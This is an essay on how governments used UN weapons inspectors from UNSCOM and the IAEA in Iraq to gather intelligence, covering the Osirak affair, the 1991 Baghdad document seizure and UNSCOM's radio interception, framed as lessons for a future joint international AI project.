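# How intelligence services have used international inspectors: UNSCOM, the IAEA and the lessons for a joint AI project

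## UNSCOM, the IAEA and the rules on inspectors' secrets

International weapons inspectors are experts whom an international body sends into a country to check that it has given up, or never built, certain weapons. They walk through laboratories and military sites, question scientists, copy documents and leave cameras behind. Spies rarely get that close, and governments have more than once used the inspectors' access for their own purposes. The best-known cases involve the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UNSCOM worked from 1991 to 1999 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA, based in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Their history is relevant to proposals for a joint AI project, a laboratory or programme in which several states would build or control advanced AI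 together, with staff from each working close to the others' secrets.

### One body imposed, one invited

After a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army from Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to admit a special commission, UNSCOM, which could inspect the sites that Iraq declared and any others the commission chose. The embargo on Iraqi exports, including oil, would end only once the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this, so a great deal of money depended on what the inspectors reported.

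The UN Secretary-General appointed UNSCOM's executive chairman and 20 commission members from 20 countries, according to *UNSCOM*, a paper by former chief inspector Ira Jacobs (1999). The chairman reported directly to the Security Council, not to the Secretary-General. Rolf Ekéus, the first chairman, calls this arrangement unique in UN history in his memoir, *Iraq Disarmed* (2023).

The inspectors' powers came from an exchange of letters in May 1991, to which Iraq agreed only under heavy pressure from the Security Council. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, describes them in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996). Teams could arrive without notice at any site, declared or not, and Iraq had no right to refuse them. They could take documents, photographs and samples, interview people, install remote-controlled monitoring equipment and fly over the country.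 Tucker considered it the most intrusive international inspection regime ever put into practice.

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and works by consent. Under its Statute, a Board of Governors made up of member states appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference, where every member has a seat. The Director General works under the Board's control. The agency reports each year to the UN General Assembly and, when a matter touches on peace and security, to the Security Council. Joining the IAEA does not by itself oblige a state to admit inspectors. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood 2013) explains that the state must first consent, usually by signing a safeguards agreement, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude one.

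The IAEA calls its checks "safeguards". It says inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, verify the stock of nuclear material, take environmental samples, and fit seals and surveillance equipment. Safeguards information is what the agency learns from this work, and it gathers a lot of it. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

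The inspected state keeps some control over what the IAEA learns and who inspects it. Most safeguards agreements are based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), which allows the agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state can insist that inspectors read especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, so that no copy goes to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. It can also object to a particular inspector at any time, though the agency's Board of Governors considers repeated refusals that impede inspections.

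The Additional Protocol, a later and optional agreement, opens more places to inspectors. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for some visits within a site they are already inspecting. In exchange, the state may ask for "managed access", arrangements that hide commercially sensitive or weapons-relevant details as long as the inspectors can still reach a conclusion. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) lists 144 states with the protocol in force at the end of 2025. Iran signed it in 2003 but has not brought it into force.

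Both bodies worked in Iraq. Resolution 687 gave the nuclear work to the IAEA's Director General but let UNSCOM choose which undeclared nuclear sites to inspect. Ekéus recounts that the United States had wanted UNSCOM to do the nuclear inspections as well, because the IAEA had inspected Iraq before the war and missed a secret weapons programme. France and Britain insisted on a role for the agency. The compromise named the Director General rather than the agency, which kept the Board and the General Conference, both wary of intrusive inspections, from controlling the work.

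### Why inspectors depend on governments

Inspectors with a right to go anywhere still need to know where to look. Iraq's first declarations were incomplete and misleading. UNSCOM sent copies to about 60 governments for comment, and some replied with intelligence on sites that Iraq had left out. Tucker gives an example of how outside information could help. American analysts had pictures of large saucer-shaped objects in Iraq but could not work out what they were. In June 1991, a human source told an IAEA team that they were electromagnets for enriching uranium by a method that most specialists had nearly forgotten.

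Governments attached conditions to such help. They let UNSCOM's chairman and chief inspectors see satellite photographs but did not let the staff keep them for study, because the resolution of the images was secret. The United States therefore lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, which began regular flights over Iraq in September 1991. It flew under a UN flag and followed UNSCOM's flight plans. Before each flight UNSCOM told the US government which places it wanted photographed, and afterwards UNSCOM's analysts received the developed film to keep. This made UNSCOM more independent, but Washington knew in advance which sites interested the inspectors, and presumably saw the pictures too. Jacobs notes that even in New York, the people who read the film were experts on loan from governments.

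The same was true of most inspection teams. Few people can recognise a germ-weapons plant or a missile workshop, and many of them work for defence ministries. Jacobs describes how UNSCOM recruited them. Its permanent staff in New York listed the specialists an inspection needed, say a pharmaceutical engineer, some translators and someone who could search a bank of computer files quickly. UNSCOM sent the list to the UN missions of friendly countries, which passed it to their foreign ministries, and the ministries chose the people. UNSCOM rarely asked for anyone by name, except for the chief inspector and the deputy. As a chief inspector, Jacobs never pressed team members to say where they normally worked, and several preferred not to, typically those with technical, translation or logistical jobs.

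These inspectors were on loan, working for an international body while their own governments employed or paid them. A body's own employees depend on it for their salary and perhaps their career, but an expert on loan returns, in UNSCOM's case sometimes after only two weeks, to an employer who may ask what they learned. UNSCOM gave its borrowed inspectors the privileges and immunities of international civil servants and told them to take no instructions from any outside government. Tucker still believed that national interests influenced the thinking of many of them, if only unconsciously, though he also saw mixed teams become loyal to the UN mission fairly quickly. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM under a Security Council resolution of December 1999, put its inspectors on the UN payroll.

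The IAEA has a much larger staff of its own. The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* puts its safeguards department at around 870 people from nearly 100 countries, including about 275 inspectors whom the agency regularly sends into the field. But the IAEA's Statute requires it to keep permanent staff to a minimum and lets members supply information, services, equipment and facilities, which is broad enough to cover laboratory work. Members also supply people, called "cost-free experts". One type is halfway between a loan and employment. According to the IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019), the Director General appoints these experts, who are subject to the agency's staff rules, and the agency pays their salaries entirely with the donor state's money. The United States alone sponsored more than 170 cost-free experts between 1977 and early 2004 and found many of them through its national laboratories,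 according to the SSTS's *Cost-Free Experts* (2004), a US policy paper.

### Was UNSCOM itself an intelligence agency?

In a paper for the Canadian Forces College, Jacobs argued that UNSCOM's work was intelligence work. He compared it with the definitions in Canadian military doctrine, which describes a cycle of directing an intelligence effort, collecting information, processing it and passing the product to a user. UNSCOM did all of this, with the Security Council as the user. Iraq's declarations were documentary intelligence, interviews were human intelligence, and the film from U-2 flights and the pictures from more than a hundred cameras at Iraqi plants were imagery. Jacobs argued that nobody could disarm a country against its will without intelligence work, and that the UN, which avoided even the word "intelligence", ought to admit what it had created. He had little patience with the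 outcry over intelligence officers on the teams, since the skills UNSCOM needed were found largely in intelligence services.

Part of this is well supported. According to Tucker, by 1996 an assessment unit at UNSCOM's headquarters was choosing most of the sites for surprise inspections, and the UN had come to know more about Iraq's weapons programmes than national agencies did. Iraq seems to have agreed with Jacobs, since it set up a counter-intelligence network aimed at UNSCOM. But the definition is broad enough to cover the IAEA, which also studies declarations, samples and camera footage. It also ignores whom the intelligence was for, which is what most critics cared about. Inspectors are supposed to gather facts for the Security Council, and they are spying if they gather them for a ministry at home, even by the same methods.

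### What the rules forbid

The oldest rule is Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, under which the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government and must refrain from any action that might reflect on their position as international officials. Member states promise not to try to influence them. A United Nations commentary treats this as a continuing duty of independence. However, the article does not mention secrets, and it refers only to "staff". That word poorly describes an expert whom a government lends for a fortnight, which is presumably why UNSCOM had to give its inspectors a separate instruction. Resolution 687 also has no clause protecting Iraq's confidential information.

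Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute repeats the Charter's ban on outside instructions and the promise by member states almost word for word. Unlike the Charter, it also forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties.

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA as a whole to take "every precaution" to protect confidential information, and forbids it to pass what it learns through safeguards to any state, organisation or person. Article 5 of the IAEA's safeguards agreement with Iran contains the same duty. A large exception allows the agency to give specific information to staff who need it for their safeguards work and to the Board of Governors, as far as the agency's task requires. Because the Board consists of governments, some safeguards information lawfully reaches the inspected state's rivals.

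Article 15 of the Additional Protocol goes further by requiring the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include principles for handling confidential material, secrecy terms in staff contracts, and a procedure for breaches and alleged breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically.

None of the four texts specifies a penalty for an inspector who reveals secrets. The IAEA can dismiss an employee under the Board's regulations. For staff on loan, the obvious remedy is to end the loan, but that returns the expert to the government that may have received the secrets. Prosecution would be up to a state under its own law, and the state best placed to prosecute may be the one that received them.

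Governments that recruit inspectors as spies risk even less. They break a promise under the Charter or the Statute, but neither Article 100 nor Article VII.F specifies any consequence. The General Conference can suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds vote, but that measure is meant for persistent violators and is unlikely to be used against a major power. The wronged state can reject the inspector and complain to the Board or, for most disputes about the agreement, to three arbitrators. Its strongest response is to cooperate less, but that damages the inspections without punishing the government that recruited the inspector.

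### Four ways for information to move

Complaints that inspectors "spied" run together several different things, and it helps to separate them by who gives what to whom.

States give information to the inspection body, such as the U-2 film and the defectors' reports that UNSCOM received. This is lawful, and the IAEA Statute invites it. But a state may be mistaken or may want to steer the inspectors, so the IAEA has to assess such third-party information before relying on it.

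Information can also pass from the inspection body to states. Many people in the field hold to a one-way rule, under which an inspection body may receive intelligence but gives none in return. The rule is hard to keep perfectly. UNSCOM circulated Iraq's declarations to get comments, and the United States learned something from each request for a U-2 flight. Private briefings by inspectors to their home governments are different from these disclosures, and Article VII.F forbids IAEA staff to give them.

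A government collects information under the body's cover when it places its own officer or device in an inspection team and gathers what it wants, perhaps on subjects unrelated to the inspectors' mandate. The information need never pass through the body, and the head of the body may not know about the collection. Both the officer who takes orders from home and the government that gives them then violate Article 100, or its IAEA equivalent.

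An outsider, possibly the inspected state itself, can steal the agency's confidential files without help from a disloyal inspector. The files show what the inspectors know and what they plan to ask. Loyalty rules can't prevent this kind of theft, so protection depends on how well the agency guards its documents and computers.

One operation can cross these lines. Suppose a government lends inspectors a radio receiver so that they can hear guards being told to hide documents, then takes the recordings home because only its own experts can decode them. The inspectors get help they badly need, but the government decides how much of the recordings they hear.

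## Inspectors who took findings to their own governments, 1981 and 1991

A government can learn what inspectors know without a hidden device if one of its citizens on the team is willing to tell it. An American at the IAEA did this in about 1980, and a nuclear inspection in Baghdad in 1991 led to a more disputed case.

### Roger Richter and the Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq called Tamuz-1. Israel said Iraq wanted the reactor for a bomb and nobody could rely on IAEA safeguards to prevent this. Roger Richter, a 33-year-old American nuclear engineer, had joined the IAEA as an inspector in 1978 and was the only American in the section covering Iraq, Israel, India and Pakistan. On 12 June he telephoned Senator Alan Cranston from Vienna. On 16 June he resigned in order to testify, giving up a contract the agency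 had just extended by five years. Three days later he made much the same argument as Israel to a US Senate committee.

In testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), Richter explained how Iraq could make plutonium without the inspectors noticing. Iraq had about 100 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that did not yet fall under safeguards. It could use Italian equipment to convert this to uranium metal or oxide and put the pieces in or around the reactor core, where neutrons would turn some of the uranium into plutonium. It could remove them before the next inspection and extract the plutonium in Italian-built laboratories, which inspectors had no right to enter unless Iraq declared nuclear material there. Inspectors came about three times a year, after weeks of notice, and no cameras monitored the reactor between visits. Richter estimated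 that Iraq could make 17 to 24 kilograms of plutonium a year this way, and the IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for a bomb.

Some of this was general knowledge about safeguards, but some came from his job, such as what Iraq had left out of the design information it gave the agency. He also cited internal IAEA documents as evidence that the agency was resisting stricter checks on large research reactors. Cranston had presented IAEA documents to the committee the day before, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents*. It is not clear where he got them.

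Richter had already written a report for the US mission to the IAEA about a year earlier, while he was still an inspector. He concluded that Iraq had a coordinated programme to develop a nuclear weapons capability within five years. The mission told him it had forwarded the report to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which knew most of it already. A State Department spokesman confirmed that officials there had read it, according to JTA's *Likelihood Emerges State Dept. May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms*. Richter described the report as his personal views plus "some information I had provided", and did not want to give the committee the whole text, so it is hard to know how much confidential material it contained.

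This earlier report looks like a clearer breach than his testimony. The confidentiality clause in the IAEA Statute binds "the staff", and Richter was on the staff when he wrote the report. He had resigned by the time he testified, and the clause contains nothing on whether the duty continues after resignation.

The senators debated at length whether Richter could read two paragraphs of the report aloud, worrying mainly about American secrecy. The State Department had told Senator John Glenn that the report was secret. Cranston answered that it contained no US secrets and that the IAEA marked almost everything confidential. The chairman, Charles Percy, read out the IAEA's confidentiality clause and left the question of IAEA confidentiality to Richter's judgement. Any secrets in the report belonged to the IAEA and Iraq, and neither had a say. Richter paraphrased the passage, but the committee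 printed the original in his prepared statement.

### How the IAEA answered

The agency strongly disputed the substance of Richter's claims. Its head of safeguards, Gruemm, pointed out in *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981) that Iraq had only about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, less than half of what the agency considers enough for a bomb. The reactor had never run, so there was no plutonium to hide, and two or three inspections a year were enough for the time being. Once France delivered more fuel, the agency intended to inspect every two weeks, and later to install cameras. In Gruemm's view, producing one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year would have required several full loads of French fuel and changes to the core that any inspector could see. Without naming Richter, he dismissed him as a former inspector "who actually was never in Iraq". Richter had also indicated to the senators,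 when they asked, that he had never been there.

A set of comments printed with the hearings makes a similar case. The heading attributes them to the IAEA, but US officials seem to have drafted them, since they describe showing the text to the agency, which confirmed the description of its plans and procedures. The comments agree with Richter that the existing checks would not have been enough to handle secret plutonium production at a working reactor, but dispute his suggestion that the agency would have left those checks unchanged. They also correct him on the number of visits, noting that Iraq's agreement allowed up to 50 man-days of inspection a year at each of its two French reactors, including some unannounced visits. The drafters had presumably read the internal IAEA documents Richter cited, since the comments discuss what those documents showed.

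Later events partly supported Richter. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had exploited the weakness he had described, hiding a weapons programme from an agency that checked only what Iraq declared. But that programme relied heavily on enriching uranium with electromagnets. Because Osirak had already been destroyed, the programme is little evidence of what Iraq would have done with the reactor.

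The agency said much less about confidentiality. Gruemm's article does not accuse Richter of breaking any rule. Gruemm himself went beyond the agency's strict secrecy rules, because many details about the Iraqi reactor had already been published, but he withheld its plan and printed that of a similar reactor in France. Cuba made the accusation openly at the agency's General Conference in September 1981. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1982), the Cuban delegate said that an American inspector had given confidential agency documents to the US mission, and that this serious misconduct had undermined confidence in the IAEA. Cuba was hardly neutral, and the same speech attacked Washington over the neutron bomb and Central America. Richter's testimony supports part of the charge. He acknowledged sending the mission a report, but did not say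 that he had handed over the agency's own documents.

Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory, another witness at the hearings, told the senators that safeguards were valuable partly because they made known where a country's nuclear plants were, what they looked like and where the material was. Intelligence services would usually get only fragments of this information. Kouts suggested that Israel's decision to bomb Osirak rested on evidence that existed because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA safeguards. He gave no details, and Israel had other ways to learn about a reactor that France was building openly. But if he was right, ordinary reporting under safeguards had helped an enemy decide to attack without anyone breaking a rule, which should worry inspected states more than one disloyal inspector.

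### The car park in Baghdad

David Kay, an American political scientist on the IAEA's staff, led the nuclear inspection of September 1991. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), he recalled that Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, had brought him in to manage the Iraq work from Vienna. He began leading teams in Iraq in June 1991, partly, he thought, because the United States was going to share intelligence with them. The inspectors wanted to confront the Iraqis with American satellite photographs, but Washington would not allow it. Kay thought the UN system could not keep anything secret.

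His deputy in September was Robert Gallucci, an American diplomat who had helped draft Resolution 687 and whom the US government had then put forward as UNSCOM's deputy chairman. The United States did not plan from the start to run the inspections. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Robert Gallucci* (1998), he recalled that he arrived in New York to find one secretary and one borrowed official, and that the Pentagon told him it had already done its share by fighting the war. He had to beg governments, including his own, for experts.

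By September the CIA was much more involved. Scott Ritter, an American who was an UNSCOM inspector from 1991 to 1998, described what happened in the London Review of Books (2015, republished by ZNetwork). He wrote that two Iraqi defectors had told the CIA where in Baghdad Iraq was hiding sensitive documents. UNSCOM and the IAEA hurriedly put together a joint team, but according to Ritter the CIA did the critical planning, Gallucci made most of the decisions, and some of the searchers came from the CIA and US special forces. This part of his account is probably second-hand, because he dates his own introduction to surprise inspections to that December.

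On 24 September the team entered Iraq's Nuclear Design Center and found papers and microfilm on the design of a nuclear weapon. According to Tucker, Iraqi minders stopped the inspectors from removing the material, and soldiers held them in the building's car park, telling them they could go once they left the documents behind. The inspectors stayed for four days, until Iraq gave way and let them leave with the papers. Ritter writes that the team seized thousands of documents, some of them clear evidence of an undeclared nuclear weapons programme.

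Gallucci told The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, that as he read the documents he began to worry that the Iraqis would take them back. During the day, before the standoff ended, he arranged for some of the most incriminating ones to be taken out of the car park, by a method he has never revealed.

Critics complained that the team had sent material out by satellite telephone, and that Washington had it before the UN and the IAEA did. Gallucci's account makes this plausible but doesn't settle it. He confirms that some of the evidence got out early, by a route he wanted to protect, but not where it went. Iraqi soldiers had surrounded the team and could have seized everything, which justified sending copies out of Iraq at once, but not sending them to Washington before they went to Blix and Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, for whom the team was working. The delay might have been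 innocent if the only working link ran through an American office and that office passed everything on unread. But if American analysts studied the papers first, the United States had early access to evidence that belonged to all fifteen members of the Security Council.

### Gateway and Operation Rockingham

UNSCOM's inspectors also had a routine channel to their governments. Teams gathered in Bahrain before flying to Baghdad and returned there to be questioned and to write their reports. UNSCOM had a field office there for this, and the CIA set up another office, called Gateway, with help from British, Canadian and Australian intelligence.

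The name and the idea came from the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their intermediate-range missiles. The CIA had run two gateway offices for American inspectors under that treaty, one in Frankfurt and one in Japan. Ritter, who also worked on those inspections, says the offices provided equipment and transport. He knew of two proposals for inspectors to collect intelligence beyond what they would see in the normal course of their work, and the CIA immediately rejected both. Part of the reason may be that the Soviet Union, unlike Iraq, had equivalent rights to inspect American sites.

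Gateway in Bahrain offered intelligence support only to the four countries that ran it, so members of the same UN team went into Iraq knowing different things. Ritter says this caused friction within the teams and concern about American influence.

Britain called its side Operation Rockingham. The name was public at first, and a defence white paper of July 1991 used it for British involvement in UNSCOM's work. Within the Defence Intelligence Staff, a small Rockingham cell briefed some of those joining UNSCOM and IAEA teams, processed information from the inspections and advised on further ones. It also kept an officer at Gateway to coordinate briefings and debriefings. The official British review of intelligence on Iraq's weapons described all this in 2004.

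UNSCOM needed leads that governments had, so the briefings are easy to defend. Debriefing is harder to justify because it gave particular governments what inspectors had learned under UN authority. Debriefing probably broke fewer written rules than Richter did. UNSCOM told its borrowed experts to take no instructions from governments, but answering questions is not the same as taking instructions, and Resolution 687 has no clause protecting Iraq's secrets. A government that had supplied a lead could also reasonably want to know whether it was any good. But UNSCOM could have sent each government a reply about that government's leads, so no separate debriefing by national intelligence officers was needed.

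Ritter describes one operation that grew out of this channel. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) had been trying to recruit an officer in Iraq's Special Republican Guard, and noticed his name in debriefing reports from Gateway. In August 1997 it asked Ritter to arrange another inspection of the man's office. By Ritter's account, Richard Butler, then UNSCOM's chairman, approved the plan, and in September Ritter distracted the officer's colleagues while an SIS man spoke to him. Ritter never learned whether the approach worked. UNSCOM could have benefited, because it badly wanted a source inside Iraq and SIS promised to share anything useful, but Britain would have controlled the agent and decided what was useful. This is one participant's account, given eighteen years later, when Ritter had become a fierce critic of British and American policy on Iraq.

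In 2003 Ritter had also accused the Rockingham cell of selecting intelligence to make Iraq look guilty. John Morrison, who founded the cell, called the charge unfounded and said the cell's only aim was to provide leads for UNSCOM. The 2004 review's description of the cell did not support Ritter's charge. There is much better evidence that Rockingham handled inspectors' findings than that it distorted them.

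### Does it matter that Iraq was cheating?

Iraq was hiding a nuclear weapons programme, which partly justifies what the inspectors did in the car park. Iraq had accepted inspectors with the right to take documents, so it had no legitimate complaint when they took proof of a bomb programme out of the country. But the inspectors owed their findings to the UN and the IAEA, and through them to governments such as France and the Soviet Union, which had to decide what to do about Iraq. Those governments had hidden nothing, so Iraq's cheating doesn't excuse letting Washington see the findings before they did.

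The defence is weaker for Richter. In 1981 he had only a suspicion, and the agency had accounted for all the nuclear material it knew of. If suspicion were enough justification, any inspector could report on any country to any government, and a Soviet inspector could have reported on a West German plant to Moscow. Richter himself assumed that nationality mattered. He told the senators that an inspector in Iraq had to consider how a bad report might affect relations between Iraq and the inspector's own country. He also said that several American colleagues at the agency had urged him to testify.

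A better argument for Richter is that he was a whistleblower. IAEA members were relying on checks that he thought inadequate, and the public had good reason to hear about it. That justifies his description of how safeguards worked and where they fell short, but not his report to one government a year earlier, which the other members of the Board of Governors were not told about.

The damage from either episode is hard to measure. Richter lost his job, and Cuba said the IAEA had lost trust, but Iraq had already been keeping American inspectors out. Kay recalled that Americans at the agency were out of favor when he first discussed a job there. He blamed the Osirak bombing and the quarrel over Israel that followed, and didn't mention Richter.

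UNSCOM became less independent after the car park incident. According to Ritter, the raid's success persuaded Washington to rely on the same kind of people for every surprise inspection. Two senior Americans at UNSCOM, its director of operations and a chief missile inspector, had been trying to balance the UN's independence against the CIA's worries about secrecy. The CIA accused them of being soft on Iraq, and in October 1991 General Colin Powell, then America's most senior military officer, demanded that they answer the charges. Their answers satisfied Powell, who dropped the matter, but both men had been forced out by the summer of 1992.

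## UNSCOM's radio interception and its takeover by the United States, 1996 to 1998

By the summer of 1992 UNSCOM could bring a trained team to almost any building in Baghdad without warning, but it couldn't force the Iraqis to let the team in. That July it had good intelligence that the Agriculture Ministry held an archive of weapons documents. Scott Ritter told the American television documentary *Spying on Saddam*, made by Frontline, that Iraq kept the inspectors outside for days while crowds threw rotten vegetables at them and the Security Council did nothing. UNSCOM withdrew the team after someone tried to stab an inspector. When Iraq let another team in weeks later, the documents were gone. Ritter concluded that UNSCOM had to work differently, and by 1996 its inspectors were secretly recording the radio calls of Saddam Hussein's bodyguards.

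### Why the bodyguards mattered

Iraq kept some of its forbidden material on the move. Ekéus (2000), in *Yale-UN Oral History*, described convoys of trucks driving around the country. Iraqis followed the inspectors' cars and reported each turn so that the convoys could avoid them. Iraq was also eavesdropping on UNSCOM. Ekéus decided that UNSCOM should listen to the Iraqis in return. He believed it had the right to because the Security Council had allowed it to use sensors.

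A small group ran Iraq's effort to hide its weapons programmes. Ritter said in his interview for the *Yale-UN Oral History* (1998) that Saddam's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, had set up cells of three trusted men. Each cell hid one programme, didn't know the others existed, and could call on the Special Republican Guard for trucks and men. Information from Israel gave UNSCOM its first clear picture of this system in 1994. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and described it in more detail. According to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), he told the CIA that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which also protected Saddam, ran the system.

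They used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, according to US and UN officials cited in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, Washington Post, 1999). Anyone tracking the weapons by radio could therefore also learn a good deal about the president's security. Ekéus said he had warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997, about a year after UNSCOM began listening.

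### Help from Israel

Iraq had fired missiles at Israel in 1991, and Israeli intelligence had a lot of practice at tracking small groups that kept moving. But for three years UNSCOM hardly benefited from that experience. Ritter recalled that when Ekéus asked governments for information in 1991, Israel sent a three-page memo. After that, Israel gave its intelligence to Washington and hoped the Americans would pass it on. US rules forbade them from sharing it unless American sources could confirm it, so it piled up in Washington. Ritter kept urging Ekéus to approach Israel directly, but each time Ekéus said this was too sensitive. He presumably feared how Iraq and other Arab governments would view it.

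An Israeli general [sic] approached UNSCOM in early 1994, and a few formal exchanges of papers followed.

Ritter returned to UNSCOM that September after six months back in the Marine Corps. He found that the commission's rocket engineers and chemists had searched the Israeli papers for technical details but had done nothing about the passages on how Iraq hid things. He asked Ekéus to send a team to Israel. Ekéus told him, "If this gets out, we're dead," but then agreed.

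In October 1994 Ritter flew to Israel with two colleagues, Nikita Smidovich, a Russian, and Norbert Reinecke, a German. They gave the head of Israeli military intelligence a proposal that Ritter still refused to describe four years later. The Israelis rejected parts of it as too dangerous but agreed to share their methods for finding a particular vehicle in a convoy. Both sides wanted a respectable reason to keep meeting, so they agreed to study photographs together. From July 1995 Ritter brought film from UNSCOM's U-2 flights to Israel, where Israeli specialists examined it with him and could add what they knew from other sources.

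Washington approved each of these trips in writing. Ritter was later accused of giving the film to Israel. He replied that it had stayed under his control while both sides worked on it, according to The Independent's *Another kind of inspector called*.

Ritter valued the Israeli link largely because it made UNSCOM less dependent on the United States. Yet from July 1995 the US Department of Defense paid him, because new UN staffing rules had prevented UNSCOM from hiring him. UNSCOM had to ask Washington for an extension every six months.

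The work with Israel soon went beyond photographs. Ritter told Frontline that UNSCOM ran six operations, called Tea Cup, in which Israel tipped it off about Iraqi attempts to buy weapons parts abroad. In September 1997 Israel told UNSCOM that Iraq wanted to buy a Romanian aerospace company and equipment for guiding missiles. UNSCOM asked Britain for help, and the British took Ritter to meet the head of Romanian intelligence. Ritter said the Americans told Britain to stop, saying that only the CIA could control an intelligence relationship with an American citizen, and that they sabotaged the operation after Britain refused.

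Richard Butler, who had replaced Ekéus that July, told the television programme Panorama that none of his inspectors had taken part in the Romanian affair. Ritter said he could produce Butler's signed permission. They are the main witnesses from inside UNSCOM to the events of 1998, and their accounts of those events also conflict.

### Scanners in backpacks

On a trip to Israel in 1995, Ritter suggested that Israeli intelligence provide inspectors with commercial radio scanners and recorders. Ekéus approved the plan, called "special collection missions", in 1996. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, Boston Globe, 1999) reported that the missions began in February 1996. Lynch's sources said the scanners were American, while TIME's said they came from Israel.

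Inspectors carried the interception equipment around Iraq in backpacks. They first worked out which frequencies the security forces used, then recorded calls by the Special Republican Guard, the Special Security Organization and the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi body that dealt with UNSCOM. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel or the United States for decoding and translation.

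Ritter designed some of his inspections to make the Iraqis react. He would fly in with a large team and tell his hosts to be ready at eight the next morning, without saying where he was going. Sometimes he chose a site where he knew there was nothing to find. His inspectors wrote down number plates and the times when vehicles passed or an official picked up a radio. If someone at another site answered a radio at the same moment, UNSCOM could guess that the two were talking and ask why. Ritter refused to discuss interception when he described this in October 1998, but the recordings would have helped to show what the two had said.

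In some of the calls, Iraqis warned weapons sites that inspectors were coming or gave orders to hide material. The inspectors could not act on these calls in time, because the trucks moving the material had left long before anyone decoded the recordings. Officials told Lippman and Gellman that the inspectors never had the intercepts in real time, and that the intercepts were valuable because they revealed Iraq's methods. Lynch's sources, however, described inspectors listening to radios and mobile phones from their Baghdad headquarters. Both accounts could be right if some of the calls were unencrypted.

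Ekéus insisted that the operation was multinational and that the United States did not lead it. Ritter told Lynch that when his team came across information about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". But the British, Israeli and American experts who decoded the recordings heard everything on them, and nothing prevented their governments from keeping information that UNSCOM discarded.

UNSCOM did have some protection during this period. Its own inspectors made the recordings, so it knew what had been collected, and it could ask more than one country to decode them. Unit 8200, the Israeli codebreaking service, returned complete transcripts. If UNSCOM doubted one partner, it could in principle give the same recording to another and compare the results.

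### How the Americans took over

By the end of 1997, according to TIME, Butler and his colleagues feared that an Iraqi search would expose the inspectors who carried the equipment. The British were also tired of working through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 per cent of it useless.

According to Ritter's account in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), Washington told Butler in March 1998 that it wanted to "coordinate" UNSCOM's intelligence gathering. Ritter told Lynch that the United States had also pressed Britain and Israel to stop supporting the operation, and that it took control of the operation in April with Butler's approval.

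TIME reported that agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad in March as members of an UNSCOM team and installed automatic receivers inside ordinary-looking objects. Other newspapers disagreed about who did the work. Vest and Madsen noted that the New York Times described a single CIA officer setting up a single device.

The receivers monitored only the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. They sent the signals to a satellite link in a nearby country, which relayed them to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland. Computers there searched the conversations for key words, and the NSA decoded and translated what it wanted.

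Washington allowed only two people at UNSCOM to see the results, Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. Israel had supplied full transcripts, but the NSA sent "tear line" versions, named for the line that divides a secret report so that its owner can pass on the less sensitive part and keep the rest.

Ritter was no longer allowed to see the intercepts, but he still had to find people to run the equipment. He said the Americans wanted foreigners with US security clearances, which in practice meant people from Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, whose eavesdropping services share clearances with the NSA. Britain withdrew its staff after the Americans refused to explain how they would use the data. Ritter then, on instructions, asked Australia for a specialist, who arrived in Baghdad in July. A few weeks later the Australian told Ritter that the system was collecting a huge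 amount of data, that nobody would say whether any of it was useful, and that it looked to him like a massive intelligence operation that went beyond UNSCOM's job. Ritter is the only source for this account, but it fits American officials' later admission that they kept part of the material.

### What UNSCOM could no longer check

American officials said they gave UNSCOM everything relevant to its work. UNSCOM had no good way to test this, because it had no recordings of any frequencies the receivers skipped and no second transcript to check for passages the NSA might have left out. Some UNSCOM officials also suspected the NSA of working slowly on purpose to hide how good its codebreaking was.

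They became suspicious enough that the Americans arranged for them to visit Fort Meade and inspect the raw material. This was a real concession, but one visit could not have settled much, because the visitors would have faced a huge amount of Arabic conversation and still depended on the NSA to show them all of it.

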